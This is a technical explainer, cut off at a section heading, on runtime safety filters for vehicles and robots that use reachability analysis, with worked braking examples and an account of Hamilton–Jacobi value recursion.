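# Safety filters based on reachability analysis

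## What a safety filter does

A safety filter is a runtime process that checks each action a controller proposes for a machine and changes any that could lead to a failure such as a collision. It sits between the controller and the motors, brakes or control surfaces. The filter works the same way whether the controller is a human pilot, a conventional control program or a neural network, because its check uses only the proposed action and the machine's current situation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists uses on road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms. Aerospace engineers tend to call the idea run time assurance, while machine-learning researchers tend to call it shielding.

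A safety filter has to predict the consequences of an action, because an unsafe action seldom causes a failure immediately. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues give the example of a car whose steering angle doesn't match the bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the track when the mistake ends, but it may already be too late for any steering to keep it there. The filter therefore has to determine whether the system can still be kept safe after the action. One way to do this is reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can reach and those it can avoid.

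### States, actions and failures

The *state* is a list of numbers that describes the machine and its surroundings well enough to predict what happens next. For a car driving straight at a wall, two numbers will do: its distance from the wall and its speed. The *action* is whatever the controller can set afresh at each control step, here the acceleration, within the limits of engine and brakes. The *task controller* proposes actions in order to get a job done, for instance to arrive quickly. A *dynamics model* then predicts the next state:

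xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ)

Here x is the state, u the action, d the disturbance, and k counts the control steps. The *disturbance* covers everything that affects the next state and is not under control, such as a gust of wind, a worn motor, or the model's own error. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, point out that a model of this form can fit any recorded behaviour if the set of allowed disturbances is large enough. In their extreme case, the disturbance alone determines the next state, so the model is never wrong but is useless because it rules nothing out. A designer therefore has to choose a set of disturbances, D, that is wide enough to cover what really happens but narrow enough that the machine can still operate usefully.

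There are two common ways of handling that uncertainty. A robust guarantee holds for every disturbance in D, including the worst sequence of them. A probabilistic guarantee assumes a distribution over disturbances and caps the chance of failure at a small value. Hsu and colleagues consider a probabilistic guarantee reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but less so for a self-driving car, where a statistical assessment may miss the rare events that matter most. Both kinds of guarantee cover only a specified class of failures under specified operating conditions. Hsu and colleagues say the common complaint that such methods promise absolute safety is based on a misreading.

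The *failure set* contains the states the machine must never enter, such as those in which the car has hit the wall. Every other state belongs to the *constraint set*.

### Not yet failed, and safe

Not every state in the constraint set is safe. Failure is avoidable from some of these states and inevitable from others. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate inevitable failure with a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is in the constraint set, but no driver or controller can prevent the crash.

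What the filter needs is a region that the machine can stay inside for ever. Control theorists call a set of states Ω *control invariant* if there is a policy π, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each state, that always keeps the system in the set:

f(x, π(x), d) ∈ Ω  for every x in Ω and every d in D

The formula means that from any state in the set, the policy's action leads to a state that is also in the set, under any allowed disturbance. It covers only one step, but it applies again after every step (the next section gives the full argument). A *safe set* is a control-invariant set that contains no failure states.

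It is usually easy to find a safe set but hard to find a large one. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot in a static environment is safe in any collision-free position if it never moves, though such a robot would be of little use. They also describe prototype self-driving cars that took the motorway off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap to merge into. The largest possible safe set, called the *maximal safe set* or, in mathematics, the viability kernel, contains all the states from which failure can be avoided forever.

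Safety in this sense is different from stability, the older concern of control engineering. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stability, which concerns convergence towards an equilibrium, from safety, which concerns satisfying constraints over time. Neither implies the other. A parking controller that always settles one metre short of the wall is stable, but it is unsafe if it overshoots by two metres on the way. An aircraft circling in clear air is safe, although it never settles at a point. Stability can still be used to establish safety, because a region is a safe set if it contains no failure states and a stabilising controller draws every state in it towards an equilibrium without the system ever leaving the region. Engineers often build safe sets this way, although the results tend to be small. When Wabersich and colleagues did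 so for an inverted pendulum, the set covered only a small part of the states that satisfied the constraints.

### Monitor, backup policy and intervention

Hsu and colleagues divide a safety filter into three parts. A *monitor* checks the proposed action, either by looking up a precomputed measure of safety or by simulating what would follow. A *backup policy*, such as braking to a stop, is kept available to keep the machine safe. An *intervention rule* determines what the machine does when the monitor rejects an action. The simplest rule hands control to the backup policy, while others search for an acceptable action close to the proposed one. A later section compares these rules.

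The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter has all three parts, with a human as the task controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The monitor detected the coming collision with the ground, and the intervention rule switched full control to the backup policy, which rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

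This division also separates safety from the task. A *least-restrictive filter* overrides only actions that would take the system out of the maximal safe set. Hsu and colleagues state that a task controller behind such a filter can still reach the best performance of any safe controller, because the filter never blocks a safe action. Designers can therefore build the task controller without considering safety and the filter without considering the task. For most robots of practical interest, nobody can compute the maximal safe set exactly in reasonable time, a problem that occupies much of the field. Working filters instead use smaller safe sets or approximations.

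### A car driving towards a wall

The car makes it possible to follow a complete check with a pencil. Suppose that it drives straight at the wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), that its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s², and that its task controller proposes a new acceleration every 0.1 s. Leave disturbances out. Write s for the distance to the wall in metres, v for the speed and u for the acceleration, negative when braking. The dynamics model for one control step is

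s′ = s − 0.1v − 0.005u  and  v′ = v + 0.1u

The failure set contains every state with s below zero. The backup policy is full braking. A car that brakes at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds to stop and moves at half its initial speed on average, so it needs v²/(2a) metres. At 20 m/s that makes 2.5 seconds and 25 m. As long as the car is moving towards the wall, the maximal safe set therefore consists of the states in which

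s ≥ v²/16

A car 24 m from the wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s is in the constraint set but outside the safe set. It has not crashed, but even if it brakes fully from that moment, it will hit the wall at 4 m/s.

Now suppose the car is 27.5 m from the wall. The monitor uses the model to predict the state the proposed action would lead to, then compares the distance left in that state with the distance needed to stop.

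| Proposed action | Speed after 0.1 s | Distance left | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 19.2 m/s | 25.54 m | 23.04 m | allowed |
| Coast | 20.0 m/s | 25.50 m | 25.00 m | allowed |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 20.3 m/s | 25.49 m | 25.76 m | refused |

If the car had taken the rejected action and then braked fully from the next step onwards, it would still have hit the wall more than two seconds later, at about 2 m/s. At this distance, the filter allows accelerations up to about 1.9 m/s².

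Suppose the task controller coasts until the car is 25.5 m from the wall, then proposes to coast again. Another step at 20 m/s would leave 23.5 m, but the car needs 25 m to stop from that speed, so the filter rejects the command and brakes. A step of full braking leaves 23.54 m, with 23.04 m needed to stop. This keeps the half-metre margin, and if the braking continues the car stops half a metre from the wall. Braking at 6 m/s² would also have been safe, by less than a centimetre, so even here the intervention rule can allow some choice of braking level.

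The result of this calculation depends on the assumed braking deceleration. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) draws the same kind of boundary for a car that can brake at only 5 m/s². That car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, and a filter designed for 8 m/s² would brake too late to prevent a crash.

### Where the idea came from

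The mathematics behind safety filters predates them. Wabersich and colleagues trace the study of invariant sets to a theorem published by Mitio Nagumo in 1942. For a set with a smooth boundary, it states that a system stays inside exactly when its motion at every boundary point leads inwards or along the boundary. Viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin and others developed from the 1970s, deals with systems that can be steered. It characterises the starting points from which at least one course satisfies the constraints forever. Hess and colleagues treat this theory as the mathematical foundation for computing safe sets.

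The engineering came from the more mundane problem of updating the software of a running factory. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described a dilemma with the usual practice of running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote. An upgrade to a minority of the computers has no effect, and a faulty upgrade to the majority brings the system down. Their Simplex architecture instead ran the new, experimental controller alongside a trusted safety controller and monitored the plant itself. They sorted the plant's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members were invited to put bugs into the running control program. They reported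 that such changes could improve the control but never degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the scheme to a process used in semiconductor manufacturing. Wabersich and colleagues credit this 1998 paper with the switching filter.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later position paper by Sha (2008), gives the plainest account of the principle behind Simplex. It is often impossible to tell whether a complicated controller's command is correct, but it may be possible to tell whether the command leads to a state that the simple controller can handle. If it does, the command is safe to execute. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had by then been in use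 for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the older laws can stabilise. The car's monitor applied the same test, with full braking as the simple controller.

From 2011 on, the control theorist Claire Tomlin and her collaborators combined the switching idea with reachability analysis so that robots could learn while operating. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) brought this work together. Earlier experimenters had relied on improvised protection, such as a trained pilot ready to take over a helicopter, an empty test track for a sliding car, or a net around an aerobatic quadrotor. Fisac and colleagues wanted a method that would work with any learning algorithm and interfere only when necessary. Their quadrotor never crashed while learning by trial and error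 to follow a vertical path near the ground, although the safety analysis used only a simple point-mass model.

### Why learned controllers need one

Learned controllers rarely come with guarantees. Model-free reinforcement learning, for example, improves a controller by trial and error without a dynamics model, and Schoellig and colleagues list its closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic". Hess and colleagues give some of the reasons: a learned controller's behavior depends largely on its training data, dangerous situations at the edge of normal operation are rare and expensive to record, conditions drift away from the data over time, and engineers find it hard to interpret a large network's decision logic.

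It is hard to show by testing that a complex controller is safe. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of test miles to demonstrate an acceptable level of safety. A filter lets engineers verify a smaller component instead. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the safety proof gets no harder as the task controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This is very useful for a neural network that its developers retrain every few weeks. Filters have also become more practical because computers have recently become fast enough to simulate backup manoeuvres or compute reachable sets for complex systems during operation.

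Industrial standards have also begun to adopt a similar approach. According to Hess and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, requires supervisory logic that keeps a learned component within predefined limits, possibly with a backup function that uses no AI. Hobbs and colleagues caution, however, that a filter does not replace the need for some confidence in the task controller.

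## Reachable sets and the limits of a finite look-ahead

The car's safe set came from a formula, because the stopping distance on a straight line is easy to work out. Most machines have no such formula, so engineers compute sets of states instead. They can start from the machine's present state and follow the model forwards, or start from the failure set and work backwards.

### Forward from the present state

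Fix a starting state and a policy, and let only the disturbance vary. The *forward reachable set* at step k contains every state the machine might then be in. It grows out of the starting state one step at a time:

R₀ = {x₀}  and  Rₖ₊₁ = { f(x, π(x), d) : x ∈ Rₖ, d ∈ D }

A state belongs to the reachable set if at least one sequence of allowed disturbances leads to it. Suppose the car is 24 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and full braking slows it by 7 to 8 m/s², depending on the road. After one second of full braking, it is moving at 12 to 13 m/s and has 7.5 to 8 m left.

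If none of the forward sets up to step k touches the failure set, the policy is safe through step k under every allowed disturbance. If one does touch it, that policy may fail, but a different policy might still stay safe.

### Backward from the failure set

To find out whether any policy works, engineers start from the failures. The *backward reachable set* for step k contains the states from which, for every policy, there is a sequence of allowed disturbances that puts the system in the failure set at exactly step k. The *backward reachable tube* for a horizon of H steps drops the word "exactly":

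tube(H) = { x₀ : for every policy π there are disturbances d₀, d₁, … in D and a step k ≤ H with xₖ ∈ F }

Here F is the failure set. From any state outside the tube, some policy avoids failure through step H whatever the disturbances are. The policy chooses each action from the current state, before the next disturbance is known. So whatever disturbances have already happened, there must be an action that keeps failure avoidable through step H for every possible next disturbance.

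The order in which actions and disturbances are chosen affects which states a system can reach. For example, a trolley on a track moves by u + d at each step, where the action u and the disturbance d can each be −1, 0 or 1. It starts at the centre and fails if it gets 2 or more away. A controller that always steers back to the centre keeps it within 1 of the centre, so the trolley never fails. If the controller had to commit to all its actions in advance, two disturbances in the same direction could make the trolley fail by the second step. If it could see each disturbance before acting, it could cancel them all and keep the trolley exactly at the centre.

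Published definitions differ on how the disturbance may depend on the control. The formula in *HJRNO* (2025) has "for all controls, there is a disturbance", which, read literally, lets the disturbance depend on future control inputs. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, allow only non-anticipative disturbances, which may depend on past and current control inputs but not future ones. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) uses the same rule. The disturbance still has an advantage under this rule because it can depend on the current action. Bansal and colleagues explain that a real disturbance doesn't react to the controller. Among all possible disturbances, one will happen to be the worst for the chosen action, and a worst-case guarantee has to cover it.

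When the target is a goal instead of a failure, "backward reachable set" may mean the states from which some control reaches the goal despite every disturbance. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, found so many conflicting names in use that they label their sets by the order of the quantifiers. They also point out that a computed set of doomed states must include every doomed state, while a computed set of states that can reach the goal must include only states that can.

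### One moment or a whole interval

The tube can be larger than the union of the backward reachable sets. Mitchell (2007) gives an example in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*. A point moves left along a line at a speed between 1 and 3, which the controller chooses, and the failure set is the stretch from −1 to 0. A point that starts to the right of this stretch must eventually cross it, so the tube for a horizon t runs from −1 to t and keeps growing with t. But the backward reachable set for exactly time t runs from 3t − 1 to t, and it is empty once t exceeds one half.

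From position 2, for example, the controller can avoid being in the stretch at any single moment chosen in advance, either by moving slowly and arriving later or by moving fast and leaving before then. But whatever it does, it will be in the stretch at some moment. The definition of the set fixes the time before the controller acts, while the definition of the tube lets the time depend on what the controller does. A safety filter needs the tube because a crash matters whenever it happens.

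A model that advances in time steps can also miss a failure. Hsu and colleagues caution that safety must hold between the steps as well. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 m in each 0.1 s step, so checking only the end points could miss a collision with a thin barrier.

### Why the forward direction is not enough

Mitchell proves that if every input is treated as worst-case, as it is when the policy is fixed, forward and backward analysis give the same result, with either sets or tubes. But if the analysis must determine whether a safe choice of action exists, only the backward tube always gives the correct answer.

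One of Mitchell's examples, put into metres, shows why. A boat moves east at 1 m/s and can also move north or south at up to 1 m/s. It starts somewhere in a box, and a barrier lies 3 m east of the box's front edge, centred on the same east-west line as the box. If the barrier is 4 m wide, the boat can always get round it, because it needs to move little more than 2 m sideways and has at least 3 seconds. If the barrier is 8 m wide, a boat that starts in the middle of the front edge can't get clear in time.

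The backward tube includes a triangle in front of the barrier. The triangle extends 2 m from the narrow barrier and stops short of the box, but it extends 4 m from the wide one and overlaps the box. Both results are correct. The forward counterpart contains the positions that a boat from somewhere in the box will reach whatever the steering. It also ends in a triangle, but the length of that triangle depends on the width of the box. With an 8 m box, it extends 4 m and touches the narrow barrier, which is a false alarm. With a 4 m box, it extends 2 m and misses a real collision with the wide barrier.

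### The maximal safe set

As the horizon increases, the tube can only grow. With no limit on the horizon, it contains every state from which failure is unavoidable sooner or later. Everything else makes up the maximal safe set from the previous section. In symbols:

Ω* = { x₀ : there is a policy π such that, for all disturbances d₀, d₁, … in D and every step k ≥ 0, xₖ ∉ F }

This set is control invariant, because a policy that avoids failure forever from one state also does so from the next state it reaches, which is therefore in Ω* too. Every other safe set lies inside Ω*, because each has a policy that avoids failure forever from any state in the set.

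In robotics, a state outside the maximal safe set is often called an *inevitable collision state*. The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* defines the region of these states for systems without disturbances and notes that it grows dramatically with speed. For the car, the region extends 1.6 m from the wall at 5 m/s, 25 m at 20 m/s and 100 m at 40 m/s.

### A plan that ends too soon

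No computer can check an endless series of steps one by one, so a filter that simulates the future has to stop somewhere. Suppose the car's filter looks one second ahead. At 24 m from the wall and 20 m/s, it calculates that the car will cover 16 m under full braking and end up 8 m from the wall at 12 m/s. The car doesn't hit the wall within that second, so the filter approves the plan. But the car needs 9 m to stop from 12 m/s, so it crashes.

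Repeating the check every 0.1 s doesn't help. The one-second check accepts a speed of 20 m/s until the car is 16 m from the wall. After one step of full braking from there, the car is 14.04 m away at 19.2 m/s, and it would cover 15.2 m in the next second even with the brakes fully on. No action now passes the check, and the car hits the wall at 12 m/s.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the same gap in robot planners: a trajectory can meet every constraint within the horizon and still end at high speed, close to an obstacle just beyond it. The problem is old. In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (2007), Fraichard complained that roboticists took motion safety for granted and defined it poorly, and in a later article stressed that a vehicle has limited time to decide and must reason about how its surroundings will change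 over an appropriate horizon. For the car at 20 m/s, an appropriate horizon is the 2.5 seconds it takes to stop.

The designer can close the gap in two ways. One is to require every plan to end in a *terminal safe set*, a known set of safe states where the machine can remain forever. The other is to extend the horizon until the tube stops growing. The table shows both methods applied to the car, with "stopped short of the wall" as the terminal safe set.

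| Horizon | Without a terminal set: nearest distance at which 20 m/s passes | With a terminal set: highest speed that can pass at any distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 9 m | 4 m/s |
| 1 s | 16 m | 8 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 21 m | 12 m/s |
| 2 s | 24 m | 16 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 25 m | 20 m/s |
| 3 s | 25 m | 24 m/s |

With a short horizon, a check is dangerous unless it includes a terminal set, which makes it safe but restrictive. A one-second check that requires the car to stop within the horizon would never let it exceed 8 m/s, even with the wall a kilometre away. Once the horizon reaches 2.5 s, the checks with and without a terminal set both give the correct boundary for a car at 20 m/s.

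If extending the horizon by one step removes no states, further steps won't remove any either. Each remaining state then has an action that keeps the system among the remaining states under every disturbance, which is the definition of control invariance. Hsu and colleagues report that the recursion for computing these sets, given in the next section, typically settles after finitely many steps, but this depends on the system and on the range of states. Mitchell's point on a line has a tube that never stops growing, and the car needs a longer horizon the faster it goes. In practice, engineers compute the set over a bounded region.

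With a terminal safe set, the filter is safe at any horizon, and a longer horizon only makes it more permissive. Wabersich and colleagues tested horizons of 2, 5 and 20 steps on an inverted pendulum. The filter's safe set grew with each increase, towards the maximal safe set.

The designer still has to find a terminal set. For a robot that can remain stopped in a static environment, the simplest choice is the set of collision-free resting positions mentioned earlier. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, but Wabersich and colleagues mention terminal sets built from safe periodic orbits, and a holding pattern would be such an orbit. A stationary car in traffic is not necessarily safe, because another car can drive into it.

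Some researchers therefore aim only for safety over a finite horizon. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) takes this approach for robots that know only what their sensors currently show, and argues that safety for all time is generally impossible to certify without strong assumptions about how the environment will change. Its filter does not guarantee that a safe action will still exist after the next sensor update. The paper adds that practitioners often leave out terminal sets and find that their controllers remain highly effective. That is evidence about typical performance, though, and a controller can still fail in other cases, as the car that passes its one-second check does.

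The objection is also weaker for surroundings that are unknown but don't move. Hsu and colleagues consider a robot in an unmapped building. The robot treats all unseen space as a possible obstacle and accepts an action only if it can still stop within the space it has seen. New observations can only add to the free space, so a stop that was possible before a new observation is still possible after it. The argument fails if something can move into space the robot has already marked as free.

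### When a finite guarantee is enough

Some tasks are finite. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) poses the control problem for a task of N steps and requires the constraints to hold only from step 0 to step N. A filter for such a task doesn't need a terminal set if every check extends to the end of the task, which means its horizon shrinks as the task proceeds. A sliding one-second window doesn't meet this condition until the last second of the task.

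The system must also have stopped moving when the task ends. A robot arm whose brakes lock after a four-second cycle meets this condition, but a car still moving at 12 m/s when its "task" ends does not. Hsu and colleagues note that every mission is finite but most last longer than the robot can predict, which is why designers usually require safety at all future times.

Probabilistic guarantees also often cover only a limited period, or even a single step, and the risk of failure grows over longer periods. If a system takes ten steps per second and each step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, it has about a 3.5% chance of failing within an hour.

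### The general safety filter theorem

The filters in the rest of this report look very different, but Hsu and colleagues prove them all safe with a single theorem. They state the theorem in terms of what the robot knows, which may be less than its full state. The version here assumes the robot knows its state exactly.

Let B be the set of states from which the backup policy, if followed from then on, avoids failure for ever under every allowed disturbance. B contains no failure states, and following the backup policy from a state in B always leads to another state in B. The theorem has three premises:

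1. The monitor is sound. If an action passes the check, the present state is not a failure, and the next state will be in B under every allowed disturbance.
2. The filter never gives up a backup that passes. If the backup's action passes, then the action the filter sends to the machine also passes, whatever the task controller proposed.
3. The start passes. In the starting state, the backup's action passes the check.

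The conclusion is that the system never enters the failure set, whatever the task controller does.

The backup passes at the start, so by premise 2 the filter's action also passes. By premise 1, the starting state is not a failure and the next state is in B. The same argument applies at the next step if the backup passes there too.

The premises as stated don't quite guarantee this. Soundness means that every action that passes is safe, but a sound monitor may reject safe actions, including the backup in a state where it would work. Premise 2 then doesn't restrict the filter at all. For example, suppose the car's monitor rejects every action within 30 m of the wall and is otherwise accurate. At 20 m/s and 31 m from the wall, coasting passes because it leaves the car 29 m from the wall, and the car needs only 25 m to stop. At 29 m, the monitor rejects even full braking. If the filter then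 let the task controller keep coasting, it would satisfy all three premises and the car would crash.

To fill this gap, an extra rule has the filter apply the backup even when it fails the check. The system starts in B because the backup passes the check at the initial state and leads only to states in B. After that, if the backup passes, the filter sends an action that passes, and the next state is in B by premise 1. If the backup fails, the filter applies it from a state in B, and the next state is again in B. The system therefore never leaves B, which contains no failures.

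The extra rule isn't needed for the filters that Hsu and colleagues derive from the theorem, because in each of them an action that passes leads to a state where the backup passes again. These include the least-restrictive filter, filters that use a barrier condition, filters that simulate a backup policy, and the filter for the robot in the unmapped building. Each filter only has to keep the backup available, and the machine may never use it.

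### What fails without each premise

The one-second check is an unsound monitor. It passes full braking at 24 m from the wall, although braking from there ends in a crash. A wrong model has the same effect, as with the earlier filter that assumes a car can brake at 8 m/s² when it can brake at only 5 m/s².

Premise 2 rules out some reasonable-looking compromises. Suppose the car is 25.5 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the task controller proposes to coast, and the backup is to brake at 8 m/s². Full braking would stop the car in 25 m. If the filter instead averages the two actions and brakes at 4 m/s² for 0.1 s, the car is then 23.52 m from the wall at 19.6 m/s and needs 24.01 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the wall at nearly 3 m/s.

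Without premise 3, the machine can fail even if the monitor and the filter both work perfectly. If someone switches the filter on when the car is already 24 m from the wall at 20 m/s, no action passes the check, and braking only makes the crash milder. A disturbance outside D, such as a patch of ice the designer didn't allow for, can put a running system in the same position.

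## Computing the largest safe set with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Engineers cannot apply the definition of the maximal safe set directly, because it covers every policy and every infinite sequence of disturbances. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability replaces the definition with a one-step-ahead calculation that is repeated until the result stops changing. To make this work, engineers ask how large a safety margin the machine can keep, rather than whether it can avoid failure.

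### From winning to scoring

The change of question comes from Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. He distinguished *games of kind*, which one side wins and the other loses, from *games of degree*, in which the players compete over a number. Whether a pursuer catches an evader is a game of kind. As Hsu and colleagues explain, it becomes a game of degree if the pursuer tries to minimise the closest distance the two ever reach, while the evader tries to maximise it. The pursuer wins the original game if that distance falls below the capture radius, and the best strategies for the game of degree are also the best for the original game.

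In a safety problem, the controller plays the evader and an imaginary opponent picks the disturbances. The score depends on a *margin function* g, which is negative in the failure set and zero or positive elsewhere. Engineers usually choose the signed distance. Outside the failure set, this is the distance to the nearest failure state; inside the set, it is minus the distance to the nearest state outside it. For the car driving towards a wall, g is the distance s. If there are several obstacles, g is the distance to the nearest one.

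A trajectory's score is the smallest margin along it, because a single collision is a failure. The *value function* V(x) is the best score the controller can guarantee from state x against the worst disturbances. It never exceeds the present margin g(x), because the score includes that margin. A car moving at 20 m/s, 24 m from the wall, needs 25 m to stop, so g(x) is 24 m but V(x) is −1 m. A negative value means a crash is unavoidable, while a positive value is the distance left after the safest possible stop.

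### The recursion

Let Vₖ(x) be the best smallest margin the controller can guarantee between step k and the end of the horizon, H. At the last step nothing follows, so V_H(x) = g(x). The earlier values come from a recursion that runs backwards in time:

Vₖ(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u, d)) }

In the recursion, the model f gives the next state, and Vₖ₊₁, which the solver has already computed, gives the best smallest margin from that state on. The minimum over d selects the worst disturbance for a given action, and the maximum over u selects the action whose worst case is best. The outer minimum takes the smaller of this future margin and the present one. Without it, the recursion would score only the margin at step H, so a car could pass through a thin barrier and still get a good score. The result would be the backward reachable set for exactly H steps instead of the tube.

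The order of max and min lets the opponent see the action before choosing the disturbance, as in the previous section's definition of the tube. Bansal and colleagues call this an "instantaneous informational advantage".

The trolley from the previous section shows how much this advantage matters. Let g = 1 − |x|, where x is the trolley's position. From the centre, the best action is to stay put, and the worst disturbance then pushes the trolley one unit to the side, so V(0) = 0. If the order were min_d max_u, the controller could see each push and cancel it, and V(0) would be 1. A filter built on this value would overstate the margin, because no real controller can see a push before it arrives.

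In continuous time, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the value as a minimum over disturbance strategies of a maximum over control signals. The disturbance keeps the advantage because a strategy here is a rule for responding to the control signal, not a fixed sequence of disturbances. The order of the minimum and maximum can wrongly suggest that the controller moves last.

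Each application of the recursion, known as a *backup*, extends the horizon by one step. The values can only fall or stay the same. Once a backup changes nothing, V no longer depends on k. The maximal safe set and the safest action are then

Ω* = { x : V(x) ≥ 0 }  and  π*(x) = the u that maximises min_d V(f(x, u, d))

### A grid small enough to solve by hand

Suppose the car's distance s from the wall is a whole number of cells and its speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step, the controller can lower the speed by 1, keep it or raise it by 1, within those limits. The car then moves at the new speed, so a car that brakes from speed 3 moves 2 cells. There is no disturbance for now. The car fails if s drops below zero, so g = s.

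Braking always gives the best value here because it leaves the car slower and farther from the wall. Each backup therefore compares the current distance with the value of the state after one step of braking.

| Speed | Start (V = g) | After one backup | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | s | s | s |
| 1 | s | s | s | s |
| 2 | s | s − 1 | s − 1 | s − 1 |
| 3 | s | s − 2 | s − 3 | s − 3 |

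Consider the bottom row. Braking from speed 3 moves the car 2 cells, so the first backup gives s − 2. This is too optimistic, because the car is still moving at speed 2. The second backup uses the first one's result for speed 2, which is one less than the distance, and gives (s − 2) − 1 = s − 3. The third backup changes nothing. Two are enough because two steps of braking bring even the fastest car down to speed 1, and the next step of braking stops it before it moves again. The final values all fit one formula:

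V = s − v(v − 1)/2

For distances up to 4 cells, this gives:

| Speed | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The safe set consists of the 16 states whose value is zero or more. In the other four states, the car has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

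The safest action is the one that leads to the next state with the highest value. From 4 cells away at speed 2, braking leads to a state with value 3, keeping the speed leads to 1, and accelerating leads to −2. Braking is safest, but keeping the speed is also safe. From the same distance at speed 3, only braking is safe, because it leads to a value of 1 while keeping the speed leads to −2.

If a tailwind can push a moving car one extra cell per step, the minimum over disturbances always occurs when it does. The value then falls to s − 2 at speed 2 and to s − 5 at speed 3, so the safe distance at top speed rises from 3 cells to 5.

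Because real distances and speeds are not whole numbers, the next state usually falls between grid points, and the solver has to estimate its value from neighbouring points, which introduces errors. Wabersich and colleagues solved their inverted pendulum on a grid of 101 angles by 201 angular velocities, which took about a minute on a standard laptop. To allow for numerical error, they treated only states with a value of at least 0.02 as safe. If V is exact, this higher threshold still gives a valid safe set, because from any state with a value of at least 0.02, the safest action leads to another such state. But the buffer makes the filter more cautious. The safe set of a predictive filter with a 20-step horizon contained this entire set, which Wabersich and colleagues attribute to the buffer.

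### Continuous time

If time runs continuously, f gives the rate at which the state changes instead of the next state, and the recursion becomes a differential equation. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, present it for reaching a goal. For avoiding failure, the control and the disturbance swap roles:

min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d), g(x) − V } = 0

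At the end of the horizon, V still equals g. The gradient ∇V gives how V changes with each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which the guaranteed margin changes as the machine moves. The max–min expression is called the Hamiltonian.

Once V has settled, its time derivative is zero, and at least one of the two terms must be zero in each state. If V = g, the present moment is the closest the machine needs to come to failure. If V is smaller than g, the machine will come closest to failure later, and the best action keeps V constant until then.

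We can check this with the formula for the car. While the car is moving towards the wall, its margin is V = s − v²/16. The distance changes at a rate of −v and the speed at a rate of u, so the margin changes at a rate of −v − uv/8. Full braking (u = −8) makes this rate zero. Coasting at 20 m/s reduces the margin by 20 m per second. This matches the table in the first section, where a tenth of a second of coasting reduced the margin from 2.5 m to 0.5 m.

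The continuous equation covers every instant, including those between control steps. It also lets us compute the safest action from the slope of V, without simulating the next state for each possible action. When the action enters the dynamics linearly, as it does here, the safest action is at one end of the allowed range, such as full braking or the sharpest turn.

But the slope does not always exist. For example, V can have a crease where a vehicle is heading straight for the middle of an obstacle and could swerve left or right equally well. Mathematicians therefore use *viscosity solutions*, a generalised kind of solution that allows such creases. Wabersich and colleagues also warn that the settled equation may have more than one solution. Any constant that is below g throughout the region satisfies it, because a constant has zero slope. If the constant is negative, it wrongly marks every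 state as unsafe. Solvers can avoid this problem by starting from g and working backwards over a long finite horizon.

*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) corrected published theorems about states with a value of exactly zero. In one counterexample, a vehicle drifts steadily towards an obstacle that is a single point. The controller can push it sideways with any strength from −1 to 1, but the disturbance can only be −1 or +1. By switching rapidly between the two, the disturbance can bring the vehicle as close to the point as desired, so the value is zero. The controller can still always avoid an exact hit, because the disturbance can't cancel every push exactly, but the older theorem implied that a collision was unavoidable. The problem disappears if the disturbance can also take all the values in between.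 According to the paper, practitioners needn't worry about such cases, and a buffer like the one for the pendulum keeps a filter away from them anyway.

### The cost of a grid

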